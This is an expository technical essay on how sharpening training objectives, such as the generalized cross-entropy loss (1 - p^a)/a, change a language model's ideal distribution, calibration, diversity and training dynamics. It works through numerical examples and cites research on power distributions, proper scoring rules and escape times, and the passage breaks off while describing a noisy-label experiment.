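# How sharpening training objectives change a language model's confidence, diversity and decoding

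## Likelihood training and what a sharper distribution is

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Developers usually train it by maximum likelihood estimation, which means adjusting its parameters to make the training text as probable as possible. A model that fits perfectly reproduces the variety in its data. If writers finish a sentence in three different ways, the model does too, at the same rates. Some uses call for less variety. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes sharpening a distribution as reweighting it so that likely outputs gain probability and unlikely ones lose it. Some training objectives sharpen by design and others as a side effect. Sharpening affects how confident the model is, how much its outputs vary, and how much computation it takes to find its most probable output.

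### Next tokens and whole outputs

A model builds up the probability of a text from small pieces. It handles one token at a time (a word or part of a word), and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole output is the product:

p(x | z) = p(x₁ | z) × p(x₂ | z, x₁) × … × p(x_T | z, x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

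Here z is the prompt and x₁ to x_T are the output tokens, the last of which marks the end. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give an output with probability 0.504. The product shrinks quickly as the output gets longer, so even an excellent long answer has a tiny probability. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003.

A source sentence might have three valid translations, with a data distribution of 0.5 for translation A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. Real data also vary in this way, though less neatly. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott et al., 2018) describes an English sentence about a president cutting off a speaker that occurs almost 800 times in a standard English–French training set, with 36 different translations. Some of this variety is paraphrase, and some arises because the source doesn't specify a gender, tense or number that the target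 language has to express.

### The log-likelihood loss

The log-likelihood loss (also called cross-entropy) on a training output is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that output. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.2 gives 1.61. An output's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The loss on a whole output therefore equals the sum of the losses on its tokens, and developers can train token by token without changing the objective.

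Write d(x) for the probability of output x in the data. The average loss is L = −Σ d(x) log p(x). The entropy of the data, H = −Σ d(x) log d(x), has the same form with the data's own probabilities inside the logarithm, and in the running example it is 1.03 nats. Subtracting one from the other gives

L − H = Σ d(x) log [d(x) / p(x)]

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. It is never negative, because log u ≤ u − 1 for any positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Substituting u = p(x)/d(x), multiplying by d(x) and summing over the outputs that occur in the data gives Σ d log(p/d) ≤ Σ (p − d) ≤ 0. The divergence is −Σ d log(p/d), so it is at least zero, and it is zero only when p equals d everywhere.

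The entropy H does not depend on the model, so any change to the model that lowers the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount, and the loss is lowest when the model matches the data distribution. *Beyond MLE* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2023) starts its criticism of likelihood training from this identity. In the running example, a model with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.26 nats. Better training could remove the 0.23 nats of divergence, but the other 1.03 nats are the entropy of the data, which no model can reduce.

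Statisticians call a loss a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, and strictly proper if no other prediction does as well. The log-likelihood loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for what happened, 0 for everything else). In the running example, predicting the true probabilities gives an expected Brier score of 0.62, while putting all the probability on A gives 1.00. Computing the Brier score requires the probability of every possible outcome, and there are far too many possible sentences to list.

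Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, avoid this problem by applying the score to each next-token distribution, where the only possible outcomes are the tokens in the vocabulary. If every next-token distribution matches the data, the distribution over whole sequences does too. They also cite a theorem that the logarithmic score is the only proper score that depends only on the probability of the observed outcome, up to rescaling and terms that do not involve the prediction. The theorem does not apply when there are just two outcomes, since one probability fixes the other. Replacing −log p with some other function of p therefore removes the guarantee that the data distribution is the ideal solution, and for some replacements the ideal solution is sharper than the data distribution.

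### Entropy, mode, power and temperature

Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one output has all the probability, and its maximum for three outputs is 1.10 nats, so the running example, at 1.03, is close to even. Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, use entropy as a proxy for the diversity of generated text, though they call it imperfect. One weakness is that three paraphrases can have the same entropy as three different ideas.

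The mode is the single most probable output, here A with 0.5.

We get the power distribution by raising every probability to the same power s, the sharpening exponent, and dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1. With s = 2, the probabilities in the example become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 before division and 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105 after it. The entropy falls to 0.85 nats. With s = 4, the three probabilities are 0.866, 0.112 and 0.022. The order of the outputs stays the same, but the ratios between their probabilities grow. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) point out in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that an exponent of 1 changes nothing and that only the mode is left as s goes to infinity.

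Temperature, the more familiar setting, raises each next-token distribution to the power 1/τ and renormalises, so for a single token a temperature τ of 0.5 is the same as s = 2. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and near 0 the model almost always picks the most likely token. For a text of several tokens, however, Karan and Du prove that lowering the temperature at every step does not produce the power distribution of whole outputs.

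### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its probabilities agree with how often it is right. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The common summary figure is the expected calibration error. One sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions nₘ in it:

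ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

A calibration figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as right. Suppose a system always outputs translation A and counts as right when the human translator also chose A. A model with the data's probabilities has confidence 0.5 and is right half the time, so its calibration error is zero. The power distribution with s = 2 gives the same translations, but its confidence is 0.658, so its error is 0.158. If a judge accepted all three translations, A would always be right and both models would be underconfident.

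*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that likelihood training should favour calibration if the training data represent the task, because the ideal solution of the log-likelihood loss is the true distribution. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts calibration only for models trained with cross-entropy. It gives no reason to expect calibration after subsequent reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers, but it doesn't rule it out.

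### From probabilities to text

A decoder is the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into an output. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so it returns translation C one time in five. Greedy search picks the most likely token at every step, which can miss the mode. For example, a different sentence might have one translation with probability 0.4 that begins with "Yesterday" and two with probability 0.3 each that begin with "He". Greedy search picks "He", which has probability 0.6, and returns a translation with probability 0.3.

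Beam search keeps several partial outputs instead of one. At each step it extends each of them by every possible token and keeps the most probable results. With a beam of two, the search keeps both openings after the first step and returns the translation with probability 0.4. A wider beam takes more computation, and no practical width guarantees finding the mode.

When a program can check answers, researchers often let a model try more than once. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability c, pass@k is 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ. If the checker accepts only translation C, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 0.67. Under the power distribution with s = 2, pass@5 falls to 0.43.

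Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used this measure for Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. They warn that putting an estimated success rate into the simple formula gives a biased answer, and they derive an unbiased estimator that uses a larger pool of samples. Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The best sharpness evidently depends on the number of attempts, since the best temperature for a smaller version of the model was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

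### Why anyone would want a sharper model

How much of the data distribution a model needs to learn depends on the task. *Beyond MLE* separates open-ended tasks such as storytelling, where users want novelty, from closed-ended tasks such as translation and summarisation, where they want one appropriate answer. Shao, Ma and colleagues argue that for closed-ended tasks the desired output is the most probable one in the data, and that a model can produce it without learning the rest of the distribution.

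*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) gives evidence that favoring likely text helps in translation but hurts in story generation. In German-to-English translation, plain sampling scored 17.4 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, while greedy search scored 40.1 and beam search with a beam of five scored 41.0. In story generation with the small version of GPT-2, greedy search got stuck repeating itself in over 95% of stories, compared with 0.23% for plain sampling.

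These results are about decoders, though, and a decoder can favour likely text without any change to training. Sharpening the model itself could help because greedy and beam search don't always find the most likely output, and exact search is too slow to use. If one output held nearly all the probability, even greedy search would find it.

The argument's first step is weak because it treats the most common translation as the best. In the running example, translators choose A only half the time, and the figures give no evidence that B is worse. Sharpening rewards frequency, and whether more frequent translations are also better will vary between datasets. A further difficulty is that the most probable output of a translation model is often the empty string, according to an earlier finding that Wiher and colleagues cite.

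### Ideal solution, trained model and decoded text

A trained translation model's most probable output can be an empty string, which no translator would prefer, so the mode of a trained model can be very different from the mode of its data. Much confusion about sharpening comes from failing to distinguish the ideal solution of a loss, the model that training actually reaches, and the text that a decoder outputs. The derivation above concerns only the ideal solution, since it assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, and an optimiser that finds the minimum.

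In practice, a trained model matches the data distribution closely in some cases but not in others. Ott and colleagues found a close match for the sentence with 36 translations. The match was looser for 500 English test sentences, each translated into French by ten people. Pairs of human translations of the same sentence had an average BLEU overlap of 44.5, compared with 28.6 for pairs of model samples, which suggests that the model spread its probability too widely. On a separate validation set, even 10,000 samples per sentence covered 24.9% of the model's probability.

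Newer and much larger models still have the problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of generated text with the log-likelihood loss on human text, which are equal for an ideal model. In base models of up to 72 billion parameters, the entropy was higher, and the gap widened as the text grew longer because each slightly odd token becomes part of the context for the next. Scale hardly helped on ordinary prose. Lowering the temperature to values between 0.95 and 0.8 sharpened the distribution and reduced entropy, but it raised the loss on human text. Instruction tuning had the same effect.

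Training a classifier with an ordinary log-likelihood loss can instead make its predictions sharper than the true distribution, even though the loss's ideal solution is not. Guo and colleagues trained an image classifier whose test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its log-likelihood loss on the test images got worse. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by becoming more confident, and it ends up overconfident.

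The decoder also affects how sharp the distribution appears. Ott and colleagues isolated this effect by replacing each of ten words in the training translations with one of two substitutes, at a rate they controlled. Samples from the newly trained models reproduced that rate closely, but beam search on the same models overused the more common substitute. Someone who saw only the beam search output would have concluded that training had sharpened the distribution, even though the model's probabilities were about right.

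## The distribution that a reshaped likelihood loss asks for

Replacing the logarithm in the log-likelihood loss with another increasing function usually changes the ideal solution, and the shape of the function determines whether that solution is sharper or flatter than the data. In *Beyond MLE*, Shao and colleagues study the general loss

L_f = −Σ d(x) f(p(x))

where d(x) and p(x) are again the data's and the model's probabilities. The score function f has to be increasing, so that giving a training output more probability always lowers the loss, and it needs a slope at every probability above zero, since training follows slopes. Choosing f = log gives the log-likelihood loss. An output can be a whole translation, a single token or a class label, and the mathematics is the same. It also applies to one prompt at a time and, as before, assumes a model that can represent any distribution.

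### From the shape of f to the shape of the solution

Shao and colleagues first prove that, for any increasing function f, the ideal solution ranks outputs in the order of their probabilities in the data. Suppose translation A has a probability of 0.5 in the data and B has 0.3, but a model gives A 0.3 and B 0.4. Swapping the model's two probabilities lowers the average loss by (0.5 − 0.3) × (f(0.4) − f(0.3)), which is positive because f is increasing. The same kind of swap improves any model that ranks two outputs in the wrong order. Ties are possible, since two outputs may both get zero probability.

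The second theorem concerns convex functions, whose slope never falls as the probability rises. (A straight line counts as convex.) If f is convex, the ideal solution is one-hot, with all the probability on the most common output. To see why, take a model that still gives B some probability and move a small amount ε from B to A. The loss changes by about

ε × [0.3 f′(p(B)) − 0.5 f′(p(A))]

where f′ is the slope of f. A already has at least as much probability as B, so the slope at A is at least as large, and the bracket is negative. The move lowers the loss, and it keeps doing so until B has nothing left. With the linear loss 1 − p, for instance, a model that matches the running example's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.62, and a model that puts everything on A has 0.50.

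The logarithm behaves differently because it is concave. Its slope is 1/p, so each further increase in p(A) helps less than the one before. Moving probability from B to A stops helping when 0.5/p(A) equals 0.3/p(B), which is when the model's probabilities for A and B are in the same ratio as in the data.

A new model would hardly learn from a convex f, because it gives every sentence a tiny probability and the slope of f stays bounded near zero. Shao and colleagues instead look for functions that are less concave than the logarithm. They apply an increasing convex function h to an increasing concave function g, so that f(p) = h(g(p)). Their third theorem compares the ideal solutions for f and for g alone. When outputs are ranked from most to least probable in the data, there is a cut-off above which switching from g to f never lowers an output's probability, and below which it never raises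 it.

The reason is easiest to see when g is the logarithm. At the minimum, no small transfer between two outputs can lower the loss, so d(x) f′(p(x)) must have the same value, λ, for every output. The slope of h(log p) is h′(log p)/p. Substituting it gives

p(x) = d(x) × h′(log p(x)) / λ

The model's probability is the data's probability times a factor that never falls as p rises, because h is convex. The factor is above 1 for likely outputs and below 1 for unlikely ones. For any score function f, the ideal solution is sharper than the data if p × f′(p) rises with p and flatter if it falls. For the logarithm, this product is always 1, so the ideal solution matches the data. The same product sets the weight of a training example's gradient.

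It follows from the theorem that the total probability of the n most likely outputs cannot fall, for any n. Entropy also cannot rise, because moving probability from a less likely output to a more likely one always reduces their combined contribution to it. The theorem gives the direction of these changes but not their size, which can be zero because a straight line qualifies as h and does not affect the solution.

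### The power distribution as the exact solution

We can work out the size exactly for the family of losses (1 − p^a)/a. The score function is (p^a − 1)/a, which is convex in log p when a is positive. As a approaches 0, the loss approaches −log p, because p^a is approximately 1 + a log p. At a = 1, the loss is the linear loss 1 − p.

To find the ideal solution for a between 0 and 1, we minimise Σ d(x)(1 − p(x)^a)/a subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. The standard method is to add the constraint to the loss, multiplied by an unknown constant λ (a Lagrange multiplier), and set the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero:

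−d(x) p(x)^(a−1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives p(x)^(1−a) = d(x)/λ, and therefore p(x) = (d(x)/λ)^(1/(1−a)). Since λ is the same for every output, it affects only the total, and the constraint fixes that:

p(x) = d(x)^s / Σ d(y)^s, with s = 1/(1 − a)

This is the power distribution with sharpening exponent s. It is the only minimum because f is strictly concave in this range. Every output that occurs in the data gets a positive probability, because the slope of f becomes infinite as the probability approaches zero.

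*How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (Lin and Ie, 2026) states the same result with q = 1 − a, so that s = 1/q. Lin and Ie describe q as a training-time counterpart of sampling temperature. For a single token or class label, the ideal solution is exactly the distribution that an ideal likelihood-trained model gives at temperature q.

In the running example, a = 0.5 gives the familiar case s = 2, where the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.85 nats. We can check the result by computing the average loss, which is 0.767 for the power distribution, 0.785 for a model that matches the data and 1.00 for a model that puts all its probability on A.

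| Loss exponent a | Sharpening exponent s | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 1.08 |
| 0 (log-likelihood) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.542 | 0.286 | 0.172 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.866 | 0.112 | 0.022 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.04 |
| 1 (linear) | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

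Sharpening increases faster as a approaches 1. The exponent s doubles when a goes from 0 to 0.5, and grows fivefold when a goes from 0.5 to 0.9. Negative values of a flatten the distribution. The formula fails above a = 1, where it gives a negative s and would favour the rarest output. In that range f is strictly convex, so the stationary point is the distribution with the highest loss, and a one-hot distribution has the lowest.

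In the running example only A gains, but the second most likely output can gain too. With data probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, an exponent of 2 gives 0.464, 0.355 and 0.181. *Beyond MLE* shows in a fourth theorem that when g meets a condition on its derivatives, which the logarithm satisfies, the gains follow the ranking, so the most common output gains the most.

The effect of an exponent s depends on how unequal the data are. It raises the ratio between two outputs' probabilities to the power s, so when s = 2, a ratio of 10 becomes 100, while a ratio of 1.03 becomes only 1.06. If a sentence had 36 equally common translations, they would stay equally common for every a below 1. The loss removes rare outputs, but it reduces a set of paraphrases to one only if one is clearly more common than the others. Shao and colleagues assume that no two outputs have exactly the same probability,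 so they don't address how ties affect a one-hot solution.

Most training sets have only one output per prompt. The data for each prompt are then one-hot, and every loss in the family is lowest when the model gives that output a probability of 1. Lin and Ie note this for both the log-likelihood and the linear loss. The losses lead to different models only if the model cannot memorise every example and has to treat similar prompts alike, so that their outputs act as samples from a shared distribution.

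A model with limited capacity also has to trade probability on one prompt's training output against probability on another's. Suppose it could give the outputs for two prompts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.5 each. The average log-likelihood loss is 1.20 in the uneven case and 0.69 in the even one, so it favours the even split. With a = 0.5 the losses are 0.74 and 0.59, and with the linear loss (a = 1) both are 0.50, so the preference disappears. Lin and Ie call this preference for even probabilities a dispersion penalty.

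### How output length changes the exponent

Because the probability of a whole sentence is so small, in practice Shao and colleagues use an exponent that shrinks with the sentence's length instead of a fixed one. They divide the log-probability by the number of tokens T, multiply by a constant k and take the exponential. This gives the score p^(k/T), the geometric mean of the token probabilities raised to the power k. When k = 1, the earlier three-token output with probability 0.504 has a score of 0.796.

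If all the possible outputs for a prompt have the same length, this is the loss (1 − p^a)/a with a = k/T, apart from a constant factor and offset that do not affect the minimum. The sharpening exponent is therefore

s = 1/(1 − k/T)

and the same k sharpens short outputs far more than long ones.

| Tokens in the output | s for k = 1 | s for k = 5 | s for k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | one-hot | one-hot |
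| 6 | 1.20 | 6.00 | one-hot |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 25 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.09 |

With k = 5, the ideal solution is mildly sharper than the data for 25-token answers, but one-hot for answers of five tokens or fewer. A model trained on answers of many lengths would have to nearly match the data distribution on some prompts and be deterministic on others. This difference comes from using k/T as the exponent, and nothing about the tasks justifies it.

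Shao and colleagues set k = 1 for their ordinary translation models, which generate one token at a time, and tried values from 1 to 8 for models that predict all tokens at once. With k = 1 and 25 tokens, the ideal solution raises A from 0.500 to 0.507. The effect is larger but still modest when outputs differ widely in probability: a translation a million times less likely than another becomes about 1.8 million times less likely. The argument that a nearly one-hot distribution makes beam search unnecessary is therefore weak at this setting. If k = 1 makes a large difference on sentences of ordinary length, the cause is probably how the loss weights examples during training, rather than the ideal solution.

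Mixed lengths cause a further problem. Real translations of one sentence vary in length, so each has its own exponent k/T. Setting the derivative to zero now gives

d(x) × (k/T) × p(x)^(k/T − 1) = λ

Solving for p(x) raises the constant λ to a different power at each length, so λ no longer affects every output equally. The solution also has an extra factor of 1/T, which favours shorter outputs. Outputs of the same length still have the probability ratio given by the formula, using the value of s for that length, but no single exponent describes the whole distribution.

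Differences in length can even change which outputs are more probable. Suppose the data contain a translation of 20 tokens with probability 0.6 and one of 10 tokens with probability 0.4. If both had 20 tokens, k = 5 would raise the more common one to 0.63. With their actual lengths, the ideal solution gives the more common one 0.455 and the shorter one 0.545. The theorem about order doesn't apply here because it assumes the same function f for every output, and a score that depends on length breaks that assumption.

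Dividing by length alone causes the reversal. If the loss is −(log p)/T, with no convex function around it, the ideal probabilities are proportional to d(x)/T, or 0.43 and 0.57 in this example. The distortion is usually smaller in practice. For translations of 23 and 27 tokens, the same loss favours the shorter one by a factor of 1.17. Differences in length between prompts don't cause this distortion, because each prompt has its own distribution.

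Shao and colleagues also tried the score −(−(log p)/T)^k, with k between 0 and 1. For outputs of equal length, this score meets the conditions of their third theorem, so its ideal solution is at least as sharp as the data distribution, though it is not a power distribution.

### The missing term

The theory of scoring rules offers another explanation of the sharpening. The linear loss is improper: a forecaster who believes in 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets a lower expected loss by reporting 1, 0 and 0. The Brier score, which is proper, differs from it by one term. Expanding the squares shows that the Brier score for an observed output x is

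1 − 2p(x) + Σ p(y)²

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Up to a constant and a factor of two, this is the linear loss plus half the sum of the squared probabilities. The sum is largest when the prediction is concentrated on one output, so it acts as a charge for being sharp. In the running example, a model with everything on A has a linear loss of 0.50 and pays a charge of 0.50, for a total of 1.00. A model that matches the data has a higher linear loss, 0.62, but pays only 0.19, so its total is lower, at 0.81.

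The same repair works for every a above zero. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao and colleagues describe a family of proper scores, due to Selten, that contains the Brier score. Rewritten as a loss with the exponent a, it is

[1 − (1 + a) p(x)^a + a Σ p(y)^(1+a)] / a

At a = 1 this is the Brier score. Comparing it with the uncorrected loss gives an exact identity:

(1 + a) × uncorrected loss = proper loss + [1 − Σ p(y)^(1+a)]

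The bracket on the right measures how spread out the model's prediction is, and it is zero for a one-hot prediction. Training with (1 − p^a)/a is therefore the same as training with a proper loss plus a penalty for uncertainty. The proper loss alone would make the model match the data, so the sharpening comes entirely from the penalty.

At a = 0.5, a model that matches the data has a proper loss of 0.785 and a bracketed penalty of 0.393, which add to 1.178. The power distribution is less accurate, with a proper loss of 0.834, but its penalty is 0.317, so its total is lower, at 1.151.

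Shao and colleagues also describe another repair, the spherical score, which is p(x) divided by the square root of Σ p(y)². A higher score is better. In the example, its expected value is 0.616 for a model that matches the data and 0.5 for a model that puts all its probability on A.

Both repairs require the probabilities of all possible outputs, so they are practical for single tokens but not for whole sentences. A sharpening loss takes little compute on whole outputs because it leaves out the term that would make it proper.

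Losses with the same ideal solution can still produce different trained models. Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with the logarithmic, spherical and Brier scores, applied to each token. All three scores are strictly proper, but the models trained with the logarithmic score learned fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets, while those trained with the Brier score were the slowest and worst. They suggest that the logarithmic score may have done better because its gradients are larger early in training, or because earlier researchers had tuned the settings for it.

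### Checking the duality theorem

Leaving out this term can also lead to errors in theory. In *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the loss (1 − p^a)/a to individual tokens and connect it to Tsallis entropy. The Tsallis entropy of order r, (1 − Σ p^r)/(r − 1), generalises ordinary entropy and approaches it as r approaches 1. In their "optimization–entropy duality" theorem, they claim that a model minimises its expected loss by predicting the true distribution, and that this minimum equals the Tsallis entropy of order 1 + a.

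The second part is correct. When the model predicts the true probabilities, the expected loss is Σ d(1 − d^a)/a, which equals (1 − Σ d^(1+a))/a, the Tsallis entropy of order 1 + a. In the running example with a = 0.5, both are 0.785. The first part is false for the loss in the main text, because the power distribution achieves 0.767. For a between 0 and 1, the lowest possible expected loss is

[1 − (Σ d^s)^(1/s)] / a

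which is below the Tsallis entropy unless all the outputs in the data are equally likely.

The appendix of the same paper restates the theorem with a different loss, which includes the missing term and is the rewritten form of Selten's score. The proof sets the derivative to zero and finds that p(x)^(a−1) × (p(x) − d(x)) must be the same for every output. The differences p(x) − d(x) must then all have the same sign, and since they add up to zero, each one is zero. The theorem therefore holds for the corrected loss, but the main text gives the gradients of the uncorrected one. This does not affect the experiments in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, though it means Wang and colleagues cannot use the theorem to show that their training loss is lowest at the true distribution.

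A review by da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence*, warns against a related mistake, which is to assume that the loss, written with q = 1 − a, equals the Tsallis entropy of order q at the true distribution. The mistake is easy to make because cross-entropy does equal ordinary entropy at the true distribution. In the running example with q = 0.5, the loss at the true distribution is 0.785, but the Tsallis entropy of order 0.5 is 1.40. Wang and colleagues avoid this mistake by using the order 1 + a, which is 2 − q.

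### Where the family comes from

Tsallis was looking for a version of statistical mechanics that would cover systems with long-range interactions or long memory. The theory includes a modified logarithm,

ln_q(x) = (x^(1−q) − 1)/(1 − q)

which is the score function of the sharpening loss with q = 1 − a. Physicists also needed a way to reweight a distribution towards its likely or unlikely states by raising its probabilities to a power, and they called the result an escort distribution. Lin and Ie trace the study of these distributions to a 1993 book on chaotic systems by Beck and Schlögl.

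According to Lin and Ie, the loss entered statistics in 2010, when Ferrari and Yang proposed maximum Lq-likelihood estimation. This method weights each observation by its probability under the model, raised to the power 1 − q. The weighting reduces the influence of outliers but makes the estimates slightly less efficient when the data are clean. Ferrari and Yang had already shown that with unlimited data the solution is the escort distribution of order 1/q. Lin and Ie's theorem is the case of this result with a finite number of categories.

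Zhang and Sabuncu introduced generalized cross-entropy in 2018 for training classifiers on data with wrong labels. It is the same family with *a* between 0 and 1. According to Lin and Ie, Zhang and Sabuncu's motive was that mean absolute error, which corresponds to the linear loss, trains more slowly than cross-entropy. In 2022 Sypherd and colleagues published another version for noisy labels, called α-loss. *Beyond MLE* presents a similar loss for text generation, intended to favour likely outputs, and cites none of these three works.

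The two aims are closely related, because the power distribution resists noise by sharpening. Suppose annotators label 90% of the copies of an image correctly and 10% wrongly. With s = 2, the ideal solution gives the wrong label a probability of 1.2%. If 60% of the copies had the same wrong label, though, the same exponent would raise its probability to 69%. The loss depends only on how common an output is, so it treats a valid but unusual answer the same way as an equally rare mistake. With s = 2, the probability of translation C, which one translator in five chose, also falls from 0.2 to 0.105.

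## How a sharpening loss weights its training examples

Training moves a model towards the ideal solution in small steps, and the loss determines how much each example contributes to a step. Compared with the log-likelihood loss, a sharpening loss gives relatively more weight to examples that are already likely under the model. This weighting matters even when every prompt has only one training output, in which case all the losses in the family have the same ideal solution.

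### Confidence times error

At each position, a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. Let p be the probability of the correct token, meaning the one in the training text, and z its logit. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), and the slope of the loss (1 − p^a)/a with respect to p is −p^(a−1). Multiplying the two gives

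∂loss/∂z = −p^a × (1 − p)

Training moves against the slope, so it raises the correct token's logit in proportion to p^a(1 − p) and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to p^a times that token's own probability. Wang and colleagues call p^a the gate and 1 − p the error. The gate is always 1 for the log-likelihood loss and p × f′(p) for a general score function f. The same product determines whether the ideal solution is sharper than the data.

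The push is strongest at p = a/(1 + a). We find this by setting the derivative of p^a(1 − p) to zero, which gives a(1 − p) = p.

| Loss exponent a | Push at p = 0.01 | Push at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.9 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log-likelihood) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 | p near 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.354 | 0.095 | p = 0.33 |
| 1 (linear) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.09 | p = 0.5 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0005 | 0.035 | p = 0.91 |

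A higher learning rate can make up for a smaller push overall, but it cannot change the ratios between examples. The log-likelihood loss pushes a token with probability 0.01 twice as hard as one with probability 0.5, while the linear loss pushes it about a twenty-fifth as hard. With a = 10, only tokens that are already very likely have much effect. More generally, *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the push is strongest at a probability of 0.5 or lower for a concave score function, and 0.5 or higher for a convex one.

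When a is above zero, raising p also raises the gate, so progress on a token speeds up further progress until the error becomes small. This feedback favours outputs that were likely to begin with. In the running example, suppose that each translation is a single token and that the model starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09 for A, B and C, compared with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the data. Averaged over the data, the log-likelihood loss changes the three logits in proportion to +0.49, −0.60 and +0.11, which moves the model towards the data. The linear loss changes them in proportion to +0.002, +0.006 and −0.008. B's logit rises three times as fast as A's, so A's probability falls at first, even though the linear loss is minimised by giving A all the probability.

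### Starting from near zero

The slope of a convex score function is smallest at zero, so its gate p × f′(p) shrinks at least as fast as p. A new model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 1/32,000, so the linear loss on single tokens starts with a gradient about 32,000 times smaller than that of the log-likelihood loss. The problem is far worse for whole sentences, because the new model gives a 25-token sentence a probability of about 10⁻¹¹³, and the gate is just as small.

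The length-adjusted score p^(k/T) that Shao and colleagues use avoids the worst of this. With k = 1, its gate is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, divided by T. The gate has a much larger effect than the sharpening in the ideal solution. For 25-token sentences, the ideal solution has a sharpening exponent of only 1.04, but the gate gives a sentence whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.8 four times the weight of one with a mean of 0.2.

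Lin and Ie calculate how long a model takes to climb from a small starting probability p₀ to a fixed target such as 0.5. They consider a single training example and treat training as a continuous movement down the slope of the loss. The probability then grows at the rate

dp/dt = p^(1+a) × ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient of log p with respect to the model's parameters. All the losses follow the same path for a single example and differ only in speed. If the length of g stays between two positive constants, integrating the equation gives a time of order p₀^(−a)/a for a above zero and log(1/p₀) for the log-likelihood loss. For the linear loss the time is of order 1/p₀. With p₀ at one in a million, a target of 0.5 and ‖g‖ = 1, the times are about 13 for log-likelihood, 122 for a = 0.25, 2,000 for a = 0.5 and a million for the linear loss.

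Lin and Ie also prove that training on many examples in discrete steps cannot beat this limit by more than a constant factor, provided the steps are small enough. Training with the log-likelihood loss can still be slow, though, because conflicting examples can slow training with every loss in the family.

They tested the prediction on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Here p is the probability of the correct answer, averaged over possible lines of reasoning. The models got no instructions about the task or the answer format, so p started near zero. For Qwen 3 0.6B, a small open model, the estimated p was at most 10⁻⁸ on every prompt in the first batch. Training with a = 0.5 or higher never produced a correct answer on any of three benchmarks. With a = 0.25, the model correctly answered 30.5% of the questions in FinQA, a test of numerical reasoning about financial data,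 compared with 21.9% for a = 0. The larger Qwen 3 8B failed at a = 0.25 but reached 45.0% at a = 0.15, compared with 38.4% for a = 0.

The best exponent in most of these runs was therefore slightly above zero, which escape times alone cannot explain. Lin and Ie suggest two reasons. They must estimate the gradient from a limited number of samples, and the estimate is most biased at a = 0. The model also learns mistakes in the training labels fastest under the log-likelihood loss.

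### Wrong labels

A similar calculation applies to mistakes in the training data. Lin and Ie consider a model that chooses between two labels when a share ε of the training labels is wrong. If the wrong label starts with a small probability w, the time that probability takes to reach a given level is of order w^(−a)/(aε) for a between 0 and 1, and log(1/w)/ε for the log-likelihood loss. These are the earlier escape times divided by ε. With the linear loss, the wrong label's probability never grows if fewer than half the labels are wrong.

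To test this, they replaced the answers to 20% of the FinQA training questions with answers to other questions and retrained Qwen 3 0.6B from the same starting point.

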